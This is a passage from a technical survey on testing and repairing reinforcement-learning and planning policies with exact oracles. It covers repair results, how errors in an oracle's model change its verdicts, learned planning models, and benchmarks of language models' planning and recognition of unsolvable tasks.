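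| Problem | Unsafe starts before (%) | Unsafe starts after repair (%) | Unsafe starts with penalty trees (%) | Runs reaching the goal before (%) | Runs reaching the goal after repair (%) | Verified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld CI | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 77.7 | yes |
| Blocksworld CA | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | no |
| Transport | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100 | 0.0 | 100 | 69.4 | 100 | yes |
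| One-way truck (30, 20) | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 98.8 | no |
| One-way truck (30, 20), ice and parking | 99.9 | 21.1 | 99.7 | 46.2 | 46.2 | no |
| Two-way truck (30, 20) | 80.9 | 0.3 | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Two-way truck (15, 10), ice | 100 | 0.0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | yes |
| Follow Car | 22.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 | no |

Repair made the policies much safer on most problems. The comparison with penalty trees shows that most of this improvement came from states beyond the known faults. On the one-way truck problem, correcting 11,349 faults individually left 95.3% of starts unsafe, but changing the leaf values left 1.2% unsafe.

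An exhaustive check proved that six of the 21 repaired policies are safe, meaning that no run from any initial state can fail. In the larger set of 47 instances from which these 21 come, it proved nine policies safe. Most of the other policies also became safer, but without such a proof.

Repair often helped policies reach their goals too, since a truck that has run off the line can't deliver anything. Blocksworld was the main exception. In the CI version, the tests found only one fault, but correcting it through the leaf values reduced the share of runs reaching the goal from 92.0% to 77.7%. Cascioli and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy starting to move in cycles. A single penalty tree also removed all unsafe starts, and with it the policy reached the goal in 92.8% of runs. When there are few faults, a developer should therefore try this narrower correction first.

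### Safe policies that never arrive

The repaired Transport policy had no unsafe starts in the evaluation, but it did not reach the goal in any sampled run. The same was true of some of the two-way truck policies. These policies had not reached the goal before repair either. The loop checks only safety, so it did not correct this.

A policy can have this problem even when it has been proved safe. The two-way truck policy on ice was verified safe, yet it reached the goal in only 13.8% of runs, fewer than before the repair. A safety-only oracle therefore cannot show that a policy is useful, and developers who use one for repair should measure how often the policy reaches the goal after every round. They would need another oracle to check whether some policy could have reached the goal safely in the runs that missed it.

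### Testing compared with verification

Testing was much faster than verification. In the main comparison, finding and analysing failing runs took about an hour or less in the cases where it finished. Solving the integer program usually took less than a second, but it took 45 hours for Beluga with five jigs and timed out with six.

For verification, Cascioli and colleagues mainly used a method from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues. Predicate abstraction groups all states that satisfy the same set of conditions, so that a program can check whole groups at once. The researchers tried verification on 19 problems, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. It reached a final answer on seven and ran out of time or memory on the other 12.

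They also ran the loop without verification, stopping when the fuzzer found no new faults. On all but one problem in the main comparison, the resulting policies were as safe as those repaired with verification. The exception was the two-way truck on ice, where 29.3% of starts were still unsafe when the fuzzer stopped finding faults. Verification then found a failing run, and after further repair no unsafe starts remained. On a slightly larger version of this problem, stopping early would have left 45.9% of starts unsafe.

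Fuzzing is therefore the better way to find most faults, but a fuzzer's failure to find more faults is weak evidence that none remain. If full verification is too slow, a developer can at least evaluate the policy from new starting states, which would have exposed both of these cases.

### Retraining on bug states

Developers can also train neural policies on bug states. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) test a network repeatedly during training. Their oracle compares pairs of states where one is known to be easier, and reports a bug if the policy gets less reward from the easier state in every one of several runs. Some later training runs start from the reported states, and states reported repeatedly are used more often.

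Training too much on bug states can make the network forget the original task. The program therefore starts a run in a bug state with probability α(1 − Δ), where Δ measures how much rewards have recently varied from run to run. With α = 0.5, the setting for five of the six test environments, at most half of the runs start in bug states, and fewer do when training is unstable.

The results were clearly positive in a lunar-landing game and a highway simulation, mildly positive in two grid games, and mixed at a simulated road intersection and for a two-legged walker. The method produced high-reward policies slightly less often than ordinary training. Eniser and colleagues suspect that it works badly when training is unstable, as with the walker, or when there are so few bugs that the network learns only those cases.

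They counted the remaining bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the extra starting points, so some of the improvement may come from practice on those states. Cascioli and colleagues evaluated on separate states, which gives stronger evidence that a repair also works in other states.

### Repair from successful searches

A bug state identifies where a network needs practice, but not what it should do there. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, also supply examples of success. They use the backtracking search from their earlier Super Mario tests to find a run that completes the level, then vary it to produce many other successful runs. When the policy fails a test, they collect the parts of these runs that pass near the failure and retrain the network on them. They increase the share of these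 examples gradually so that the policy does not change too abruptly.

In two Mario levels, the researchers compared repair with simply training for longer:

- In level 3, one round of repair brought test failures close to zero, but the policy still scored badly because it kept failing at a place that no test covered. After the researchers added examples from that place, a second round also improved the score.
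- In level 4, the first round corrected most of the known failures but caused new ones elsewhere, so the policy became less safe overall. After the second round, only one test still failed, in three of five repetitions.

Longer training did not make the policy safer in level 3, and could make it less safe in level 4. In a grid world with lava, repair reduced the share of failed tests to 0.62%. The study's text gives the original share as 16%, but its chart only goes up to about 3%, so the correct figure may be 1.6%.

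This kind of retraining gives no guarantee for any particular decision, as level 4 shows. After each round, a developer has to rerun all the earlier tests and look for new failures. The integer program at least guarantees that no known fault returns.

### Local repairs with a proof for learned controllers

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) provides a similar guarantee for some controllers trained by gradient descent. These controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. They can be written exactly as digital circuits, so a small extra circuit can change the action in chosen cells without changing the others.

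Their program, ReachECO, computes the states the controller might reach, working forward in time and grouping the states into boxes that cover ranges of positions and speeds. If a box can lead to a failure, the program searches for another action that keeps every state in the box safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for actions that keep the system safe for one step longer. This resembles backward fault analysis but handles many runs at once. Two corrections may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then combines them.

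ReachECO repaired five cruise controllers that have to follow another car without hitting it. When it was given only the definition of a collision, it took 19 seconds on average, changed the action in about 13% of cells and proved all five repaired controllers safe for an unlimited time. When it was also given the exact unsafe region, the states from which a collision can't be avoided, the average time fell to 2 seconds and the share of changed cells to about 8%. Retraining the same type of controller on its verification failures, also with the unsafe region known, changed about 97% of cells.

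ReachECO's safety proofs are reliable for its model, but its changes do not always correspond to faults, because its boxes can include states the system would never reach. One simulated car had no failures in 1,000 test runs, yet ReachECO had to change 39 cells before it could prove the car safe. Kresse and colleagues say these cells may contain rare failures that the runs missed, or may have needed changing only because the boxes were too large. An exact oracle could distinguish these cases on a finite model, but no algorithm can always decide which states are reachable in sufficiently general continuous systems.

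## When the oracle's model is wrong

An exact oracle's answers are guaranteed to be correct only for its transition model. If the model differs from the environment, the oracle may attribute an unavoidable failure to the policy, or classify a failure as unavoidable when a better policy would have prevented it.

Suppose the truck's real brakes are slightly weaker than modelled. In the model, a truck that brakes at speed 5 slows to 4 and then moves 4 positions. The real truck moves 5 positions before slowing to 4, so each braking step takes it one position further than predicted. From speed v, the modelled truck stops after v(v − 1)/2 positions and the real one after v(v + 1)/2. For v = 5, that is 10 and 15 positions.

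Suppose a policy keeps speed 5 from position 0 until the truck runs off the line at position 20. The oracle reports that the fault was keeping the speed at position 10 instead of braking, since the modelled truck could still have stopped at 20. But braking there would have taken the real truck to 15, 19 and then 22. Its last chance to brake in time was at position 5, so the oracle misses the decision that caused the crash. If a developer corrects the policy only at position 10, it will pass the test in the model, but the real truck will still crash.

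### Which mismatches cause which errors

When the oracle checks worst-case safety, the min-max update determines which way many model errors shift its verdicts. An extra action in the model gives the policy another option, so it can only change verdicts from unsafe to safe, while an extra outcome adds another danger and can only do the reverse. The table shows how each mismatch can affect the verdict on a state.

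| Mismatch | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a real action | The truck has a handbrake that the model leaves out | Wrong excuse |
| The model has an action that does not exist | The modelled handbrake is broken in reality | Wrong blame |
| The model lacks a real outcome | The brakes sometimes fail | Wrong blame |
| The model has an outcome that never occurs | The model allows brake failures that never happen | Wrong excuse |
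| A number is too favourable | The real brakes are weaker than modelled | Wrong blame |
| A number is too unfavourable | The real brakes are stronger than modelled | Wrong excuse |
| The time steps or the abstraction are too coarse | The truck hits a barrier between two modelled positions | Either, here wrong blame |
| The policy cannot see part of the state | Only the oracle has information about worn brakes | Wrong blame |

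If the oracle's model misplaces the edge of the safe region, it also changes which decision counts as the fault. The oracle can then flag a sound decision and miss the faulty one, as with the weak brakes.

Omitting one action from the model can change many of the oracle's verdicts. On the icy one-way line that Cascioli and colleagues tested, no policy starting from the initial states is safe. When a parking action is added, a safe policy exists, and their repair loop found one for the smaller of two instances. If a real truck could park but the model omitted this action, the oracle would not count any crash as the policy's fault on a run that never entered the model's safe region.

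Coarse time steps can make the model underestimate the truck's stopping distance. If the real truck slows continuously, losing one unit of speed per unit of time, it needs v²/2 positions to stop. A model with time step τ that reduces the speed before moving the truck predicts v²/2 − vτ/2. At speed 5, the true distance is 12.5, but the model predicts 10 for τ = 1 and 11.25 for τ = 0.5. Halving the step halves the error but doubles the number of steps the search has to look ahead.

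### What the policy cannot see

An oracle usually has the complete state, even if the policy does not. In one experiment, *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* removed from an agent's state the variable that records whether a grid cell contains lava. The original agent had completed every solvable task, but the agent without that variable failed about 2,138 of roughly 3,185. AIProbe, the study's testing tool, counts all of these failures as agent errors, because its definition of an agent error includes missing state features. That classification is reasonable for the system as a whole, but more training would not help a policy that never receives the information it needs.

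To judge the policy alone, a tester has to ask whether some policy with the same observations would have avoided the failure. Suppose a policy cannot see whether the truck's brakes are good or weak. It can still brake at position 5, which is safe in both cases, so a crash counts as a failure of the policy. But suppose the road forks, one branch is icy, and the policy cannot tell which. No single choice is then safe in both cases. An oracle with the full state would still report an avoidable failure whenever the policy picked the icy branch, because the other branch was safe.

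The fairer question is whether a policy that sees only part of the state can stay safe with more than a given probability. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) reports that no algorithm can answer this in general. The paper's method may run forever, but it checks any controller it returns against the model. Such a controller would prove that the tested policy could have met the safety requirement with the information it had.

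Shields, which block unsafe actions at run time, have the same problem. In a case study, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) found that an agent can be less likely to reach an unsafe state when its shield allows for perception errors than when the shield assumes perfect perception.

### Why "unrecoverable" is harder to check

When an oracle classifies a state as recoverable, it can supply a plan or policy that a tester can try in the real environment. For example, if a plan stops a real truck in time, the crash was avoidable, even if the model has errors. If the plan fails, another might still work.

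A state is unrecoverable only if every sequence of actions from it fails. One successful run would disprove the oracle's verdict that a state is unrecoverable, but a failed run rules out only one sequence. With three actions to choose from at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 sequences, and even a tester who tried them all would miss any action that the modeller forgot to list. Real runs can therefore reveal fairly easily that a policy was wrongly blamed for a failure, but they tend to miss cases where it was wrongly excused.

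In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) pair a learned driver with a safety controller that searches for a safe sequence of actions. If none exists, they say only that a violation is "inevitable based on the given model".

Random outcomes weaken the positive verdict too. One success shows only that the failure was avoidable given the random outcomes in that run, whereas a claim of worst-case safety covers every possible outcome. If the oracle's policy failed in 10% of runs, it would succeed 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time. Thirty successful runs are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs.

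### Replaying the oracle's plan

Replay can work even when the oracle's model is rough. Zhou and colleagues tested their driver on a roundabout with a frictionless patch of road in the CARLA driving simulator. Their safety controller approximated the car with a simple bicycle model. On the patch, the learned driver skidded out of its lane and stayed out, and its average distance from the middle of the lane rose from 0.27 to 1.7 metres. With the safety controller, the average was 0.81 metres, and the car returned to its lane within the required five seconds.

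The controller made a new plan from the car's current state at every step, which probably helped it cope with errors in the model. A tester who replays a fixed sequence of actions loses this advantage, because small errors add up. Replaying a policy that reacts to the observed state is therefore better. Success in a simulator may still not carry over to a road. Finding a safe sequence took 0.39 seconds on average, and a real car at the target speed of 8 metres per second would travel about three metres in that time.

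Replay on a physical system can also cause damage, so testers should prefer reversible actions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a robot controller that does this with plans from a foundation model. The controller carries out an irreversible action only after physical measurements have confirmed the action's preconditions. It may try a reversible action on an assumption that turns out to be false, because later measurements will expose the error and little is lost except time. The safety proof doesn't depend on the planner being reliable, but it holds only if the action descriptions list every change each action makes.

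### Checking predictions against observations

A conformance check tests whether the next state observed at each recorded step is among those the model predicts. For the truck with weak brakes, a single braking step from position 10 at speed 5 exposes the error, because the model predicts position 14 and the truck arrives at 15.

A policy that never brakes produces no data about braking, so its logs can match the model perfectly even if the model is wrong about braking. The oracle's verdict can then be wrong too, because it depends on actions the policy did not take. A tester therefore needs data on the alternative actions the oracle considers, as well as from the policy's own runs. Rare outcomes require a lot of data. For example, if the brakes fail in 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. No amount of data can prove that an outcome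 included in the model never occurs in reality.

The method in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) is well suited to improving an oracle's model. It learns a model from recorded runs, computes the policy most likely to succeed in that model, runs it in the environment, and learns a better model from the new runs. Some of the resulting policies earned more reward than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, so the models must have been fairly accurate in the states those policies visited. The paper does not use these models to evaluate trained agents, which it leaves to future work.

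### Bracketing the truth

A tester who cannot establish the right model can use two, an optimistic one that is more favourable than reality and a pessimistic one that is less favourable. The optimistic model contains every action that might exist and lets the planner choose the outcome of any uncertain effect. The pessimistic model contains only actions that certainly exist and leaves uncertain effects to chance. A state that is safe in the pessimistic model is safe in reality, and a state that is unsafe in the optimistic model is unsafe in reality. If the two models disagree, the tester cannot tell whether the state is safe.

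Suppose the tester is unsure whether the truck slows before or after each move. At speed 5, it needs either 10 or 15 positions to stop. Positions 0 to 5 are safe in both models, positions 11 to 20 are unsafe in both, and positions 6 to 10 remain undecided. For the policy that keeps its speed, the crash is still avoidable at position 5 and unavoidable at position 15 in both models. The fault was therefore keeping the speed at either position 5 or position 10, and the tester could find out which with a single test of the brakes.

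Over all positions and speeds, the optimistic model has 112 safe states and the pessimistic one has 91, so the verdict is uncertain for only 21 states. The method is much less useful when the two models differ greatly. For example, if the pessimistic model allows any number of brake failures, the tester can never confirm that a moving truck could have been saved.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the idea to a set of candidate models. Its learning agent takes only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate and discards candidates that contradict its observations. The safety proof requires the accurate model to be in the set from the start. A test oracle could work the same way, but it would have to find one policy that is safe in all candidates, because the icy fork shows that a separate safe policy for each candidate is not enough.

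### Uncertain probabilities

Probabilities estimated from data need a similar allowance for error. Suppose the brakes failed in 5 of 50 attempts. The estimated failure rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Even the best policy would crash in between 16% and 71% of runs over that interval when starting from position 10 at speed 5 in the original model, because the truck needs five successful braking attempts in a row.

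This range is too wide to tell whether a policy that crashes in half of its runs has a bug, although a policy that always crashes from there clearly does worse than necessary. With 500 failures in 5,000 attempts, the range for the best policy's crash rate narrows to between 38% and 44%, so the policy that crashes half the time also has a bug.

Researchers have developed this approach for shields. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns models from an agent's experience in slippery grid worlds and finds that shields built from more data prevent more violations. However, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shields based on single estimates of the probabilities can violate the safety requirement, and uses sets of possible probabilities instead. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, at a confidence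 level chosen in advance, a shield based on probability intervals allows only actions that are sufficiently safe in the true process. Such a shield may also block actions that are safe enough.

Intervals do not help if the structure of the model is wrong. Suppose the brakes get wet on one day in ten, always fail on those days and always work on the others. The overall failure rate is still 10%, but the best policy crashes in 10% of runs from position 10, compared with 41% if each attempt failed independently. That is outside even the wide range calculated from 50 attempts.

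### Measuring the accuracy of a learned model

A program can also learn a planning model from recorded transitions. In *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026) trained a neural network to recover the preconditions and effects of actions. An action schema describes an action, such as "unload a package from a truck", for any suitable objects, so a schema learned from a small problem also applies to larger ones. The network was given the complete states before and after each action. In the hardest setting, the only other input was the action's name.

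To measure the learned model's accuracy, they compared the next states it allows for each action with those the true model allows. Precision is the share of predicted next states that are real, and recall is the share of real next states that the model predicts. If precision is below 1, a planner may return invalid plans, so a test oracle may report a bug that the policy doesn't have. The oracle may also miss a real bug if recall is below 1, because the planner may not find valid plans that exist.

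This interpretation holds for deterministic planning, where the planner can choose each next state. In worst-case safety analysis, an extra outcome of an action adds a danger, so the effects of the two errors are reversed. A developer therefore has to count missing actions and missing outcomes separately.

A model can predict next states with high precision and recall and still give wrong verdicts. Suppose the original truck model, which calls 112 states safe, is wrong only about braking at speed 1. The real brakes can slow the truck to speed 1 but can't stop it. The truck is standing in 21 of the 112 states, with two actions in each, and moving in the other 91, with three actions in each, so the model predicts 315 next states. Only the 21 predictions for braking at speed 1 are wrong, so precision and recall are both 294/315, or about 93%. But every safe policy for a moving truck depended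 on that braking step. Without it, a moving truck never stops and eventually runs off the line, so the model's verdict is wrong for all 91 moving states, or 81% of the states it calls safe.

### What learned models get wrong

Reiter and colleagues trained models on random walks in one small problem per domain and tested them on 1,500 states from three larger problems. With action names only, all ten training runs produced a perfect model in 9 of 14 domains. The table shows three of the other five domains, plus Spanner.

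| Domain | Average precision | Average recall | Runs with perfect precision | Runs with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Logistics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 10 | 9 |
| Sokoban | 1.00 | 0.98 | 10 | 2 |
| Satellite | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

In Sokoban, every next state the learned models predicted in the tests was real, so a plan found with such a model is probably valid. But in eight of the ten runs, the model missed some real next states, so a finding that a state is unsolvable is less reliable. Reiter and colleagues attribute the missed states to dead ends. Once a random walk has pushed a box into a corner, it can no longer reach whole regions of the state space. When they added an action that pulls boxes back, all ten runs produced a perfect model. Data can therefore be scarce in domains where checking for dead ends matters most.

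Errors in the observed states cause different problems. When the researchers flipped an average of one fact per transition, all five Spanner models still had perfect recall, but none had perfect precision, probably because the learner drops preconditions that the faulty data seem to violate. If it dropped the condition that a spanner must still be usable, a tester would conclude that one spanner can tighten every nut. In the 2022 tests of Spanner policies, about 140 failures per problem were unavoidable, and a tester using a model without this condition could wrongly report most of them as bugs.

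### What conservative learning guarantees

A conservative learner avoids invalid plans by allowing an action only where its data support it. It first treats every fact as a possible precondition and removes a fact only after seeing the action succeed without it. The true preconditions held in every successful example, so the learner never removes them. It also records each change it sees as an effect, so it can miss an effect only if that fact was already true in every example. Such a fact remains a precondition, so it is already true whenever the learned model allows the action.

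Any plan that works in a conservatively learned model also works in reality, provided that the data are free of errors, the states are fully visible, each action always has the same effects, and the learner matches the objects in its examples correctly. But a plan that works in reality can fail in the model, because a fact that happened to be true in all the examples remains as a false precondition. The learner of Reiter and colleagues also favours strict preconditions, though it has no guarantee that its plans work in reality. In one Logistics run, it learned that unloading requires the city to have a location other than the airport, because this was always true in the training problem. An oracle with a conservative model can prove that a state is solvable, but not that it is a dead end.

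Stronger guarantees depend on stronger assumptions. *SkillWrapper* (2025) presents a method for learning planning models of robot skills and proves that any correct model the method learns is sound and complete. But a model is correct only if it captures exactly where each skill succeeds and what it achieves, and a tester would need to find that out.

### Models written by language models

Language models can write planning models from plain-language descriptions. This is riskier than having them write plans, because if the planning model is wrong, a plan validator will accept plans that fail in reality. A missing precondition causes no syntax error and may make planning easier, so nothing looks wrong until someone carries out a plan.

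A tester should check a machine-written model against observed transitions and replay its plans, just as they would for a learned model. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly warns that learned "world models", which predict future observations, may make plausible predictions that are not precise enough for safe decisions.

### Where policy-testing studies assume the problem away

Most of the policy-testing experiments described so far could not have revealed a mismatch between the oracle's model and the environment. Jain and colleagues trained their new policies on the same JANI models that their oracle searches. Cascioli and colleagues evaluated their repaired policies in the models they had used to find the faults. The definitions of Schmalz and Jain refer only to the given transition function, with no separate environment that could differ from it. Steinmetz and colleagues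 ran their policies in the planning problem itself, so the policy's result and the best possible result come from the same model.

This is a sensible way to compare search algorithms, because any difference in the results must come from the algorithms. But it gives no estimate of how often the verdicts would be wrong for a real vehicle.

The AIProbe paper lists differences between simulation and reality among the possible causes of agent errors, but its experiments could not detect such errors because both the agent and the planner ran in the simulator.

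Zhou and colleagues used a bicycle model that differed from the environment. They reported how well the car drove but not how far off the model's predictions were, so we can't tell how much error their controller tolerates or whether it ever wrongly judged a violation to be inevitable. Their experiment also shows a related risk for repairs. After they removed the frictionless patch, a policy trained on the controller's corrections briefly cut across the inner edge of the lane. A second repair method, which kept the policy closer to the original, avoided this.

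Researchers could use the existing test problems to measure how errors in the oracle's model affect its verdicts. They could train and run a policy in one version of the truck problem, give the oracle a version with slightly different brakes, and count how many verdicts change.

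## Language models tested in worlds that a planner can solve

If an oracle's model defines the world, as the rules of a puzzle do, the two cannot differ. Such worlds are useful for testing language models, which act as policies when they read a description of a situation and reply with an action or a whole plan. The tests can measure whether a language model produces valid plans, whether it recognises that a goal is unreachable, and whether it keeps the goal reachable while acting. The best language models now do well at producing plans. The evidence on recognising unreachable goals comes from weaker models, and success rates alone do not show how often a model makes the goal unreachable.

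### Checking a plan against a hidden model

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) describes 50 planning tasks in ordinary language. The validation program VAL checks each plan against a PDDL model of the task, which the language model never sees. Suppose a package is at A, the truck is at B, and a language model proposes to load the package at A, drive to B and unload it. VAL rejects the first action and reports the missing precondition, that the truck must be at A. A person reading the plan quickly might miss the mistake.

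The validator, VAL, checks the language model's output in two settings. Offline, the model writes a complete plan, and VAL checks it once. Online, the model issues one action at a time, and VAL checks each new action together with all earlier actions. The model may also query the current state before it acts. An action whose preconditions don't hold ends the attempt, because such an action could be unsafe or illegal in a deployed system.

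All four models did worse online than offline, though a model should do at least as well online, since it can request the task description, write a full plan and then carry it out. GPT-4o had the best offline result when prompted to reason step by step, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, while the best online result was 16. The models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and invalid actions ended about two thirds of their online attempts at solvable tasks.

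The researchers deliberately chose older models without special training in reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that a model can act less well than its score for written plans suggests.

### The newest results on producing plans

PlanBench, a benchmark from 2023, was long the usual test. According to *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (2025), it covers plan generation, plan verification, replanning and several other tasks. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, so they are now too easy to separate the best models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench datasets, with or without a planner. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, averaged 76.6% alone and 91.6% with a planner.

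Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 much larger tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. The researchers then repeated the test with every action, object and property renamed to a random string. The table compares two language models with Scorpion Maidu, the planner that solved the most tasks.

| Domain | Task size | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
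|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5–477 blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 4–284 children | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 12–899 tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 1–470 passengers | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 1–29 rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 1–78 boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 1–474 spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
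| Transport | 3–49 vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All | | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and several of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, solved only 20 of the 360 tasks. Stronger models have appeared since this test and would probably solve more of the tasks.

Renaming makes no difference to a planner, which uses names only to tell symbols apart. After renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified familiar puzzles despite the random names, which may have helped it. However, it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in these four domains after renaming. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

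### How a planner answers "can this still become true?"

A tester needs questions with known answers to check whether a model recognises what is unreachable. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) generates yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from PDDL models of 13 domains, including Alfworld, a text-based world of household tasks.

Reachable facts are easy to produce, because any fact that holds at the end of a sequence of valid actions is reachable. For unreachable ones, the researchers use three methods:

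- They ignore everything that actions destroy, as the dead-end detector h-max does, and look for facts that still never become true.
- They look for pairs of facts that exclude each other. For instance, a ferry can't be empty and have a car on board.
- They take facts that no action ever changes and that are false at the start. A car, for example, never becomes a location.

These methods miss many unreachable facts, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a model would recognise the dead ends that are hardest for planners.

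*ACPBench Hard*, by Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), uses open-ended questions. A model has to name a fact that can never become true, or state that there is none. If the fact it names is not on a stored list of unreachable facts, a planner tries to solve a new task with that fact as the only goal. The answer is wrong if the planner finds a plan and right if it proves that no plan exists.

For questions about actions that can never become possible, the planner's goal is to make all of an action's preconditions true at once. These questions are harder because the preconditions may be reachable separately but not together.

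The same trick can show whether a fact must become true on the way to the goal. Planning researchers call such a fact a landmark. To check whether a package has to be on the truck at some point, the program adds the statement "the package has never been on the truck" to both the starting state and the goal. Every action that loads the package makes the statement permanently false. If the new task has no plan, every plan for the original task must load the package.

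### Why bigger models did not answer these questions much better

Among the models that Kokel and colleagues tested, the best scores were 68% for naming an unreachable fact and 13% for naming an impossible action. Many correct answers about actions required little insight. Of the 16 from OpenAI's o1-preview, nine were that no impossible action exists, and four were that a block can't be stacked on or taken off itself.

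Newer open-weight models still find these questions difficult. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then compared statistical explanations of the scores. The best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from assuming two separate abilities, with the probability of a correct answer given by

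P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If the two parts are 0.9 and 0.1, the model answers correctly only 9% of the time.

The first ability mainly affects questions about single actions and their immediate effects. It improved with model size and longer reasoning. The second mainly affects questions about reachability and landmarks, and it hardly improved.

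To find the cause, Huang and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, different kinds of help. When it reasoned step by step, it named an unreachable fact correctly in 56.9% of cases. With a complete, verified list of what was reachable, it scored 70.0%. When it had to write a program to compute the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem incorrectly or its program explored the states incorrectly. Across all eight kinds of question, the program explored the states correctly in only 325 of 1,040 cases, but the model's answers in those cases were all right.

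Exploring the possible states is therefore only part of the difficulty. Even with the complete list, the model correctly answered just 10.0% of the questions about impossible actions.

Accuracy also depends on the format of the question. Averaged over the models, accuracy on reachable facts was 76.9% for yes-or-no questions but 28.5% when the model had to name a fact. For actions, the figures were 63.0% and 2.8%. Guessing gives 50% on yes-or-no questions if both answers are equally common, so 63% is a weak result.

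Huang and colleagues did not test the largest proprietary models, which may do much better. No one has yet run the same questions on the models that now rival planners, so those models' high scores for producing plans are not evidence that they can also recognise dead ends.

### Tasks that have no solution

Ten of the 50 tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built are impossible. In one kind, the researchers removed the only truck in the city where a package has to go. In another, the goal is a tower in which the blocks would have to form a circle. The researchers told the models how to report that a task is unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Of the 22 correct reports offline, 13 were for one task in which a robot's grippers could never pick anything up.

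False reports that no plan exists were even rarer, occurring in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. Claims that a task was impossible were therefore almost always correct, which makes them worth checking with a planner. The absence of such a claim is very weak evidence that a plan exists.

The same models attempted the solvable tasks, so the results show whether the models that plan well also recognise impossible tasks. The table gives five of the 36 combinations of model and method.

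| Model | Method | Solvable tasks solved, of 40 | Impossible tasks recognised, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Reason step by step, then plan | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | List subgoals, then plan | 30 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | List subgoals, then plan | 26 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Write a plan, then correct its form | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Act online, one step at a time | 16 | 4 |

These two stronger models made 27 of the 32 correct reports, so there is some connection between the abilities. But within each model, the methods that produced the most plans were not the ones that recognised the most impossible tasks. With only ten impossible tasks, the differences between methods could be due to chance.

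Models trained to reason may do better, although the early evidence is not encouraging. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which o1-preview, now two years old, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

### Using a model checker to test explanations

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, from August 2026, turns a model checker's exact results into questions about an environment. A language model's answers show whether it understands the environment well enough to explain a policy's decisions.

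Take the truck at position 10 with speed 5, where each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and the highest probability of stopping by position 20 is V = 0.59. Each action also has a value Q, which is the probability of success if the truck takes that action first and then drives as well as possible. Braking has a value of 0.59, while keeping the speed or accelerating has a value of 0. These results supply the answers to several questions:

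- How likely is success from here? The answer is 59%.
- Which action is best? The answer is braking.
- How do the actions rank? Braking comes first, and the other two tie, so a model may put them in either order.
- Does a given set of states contain a dead end? It does if V = 0 for any of them, as at position 15 with speed 5.

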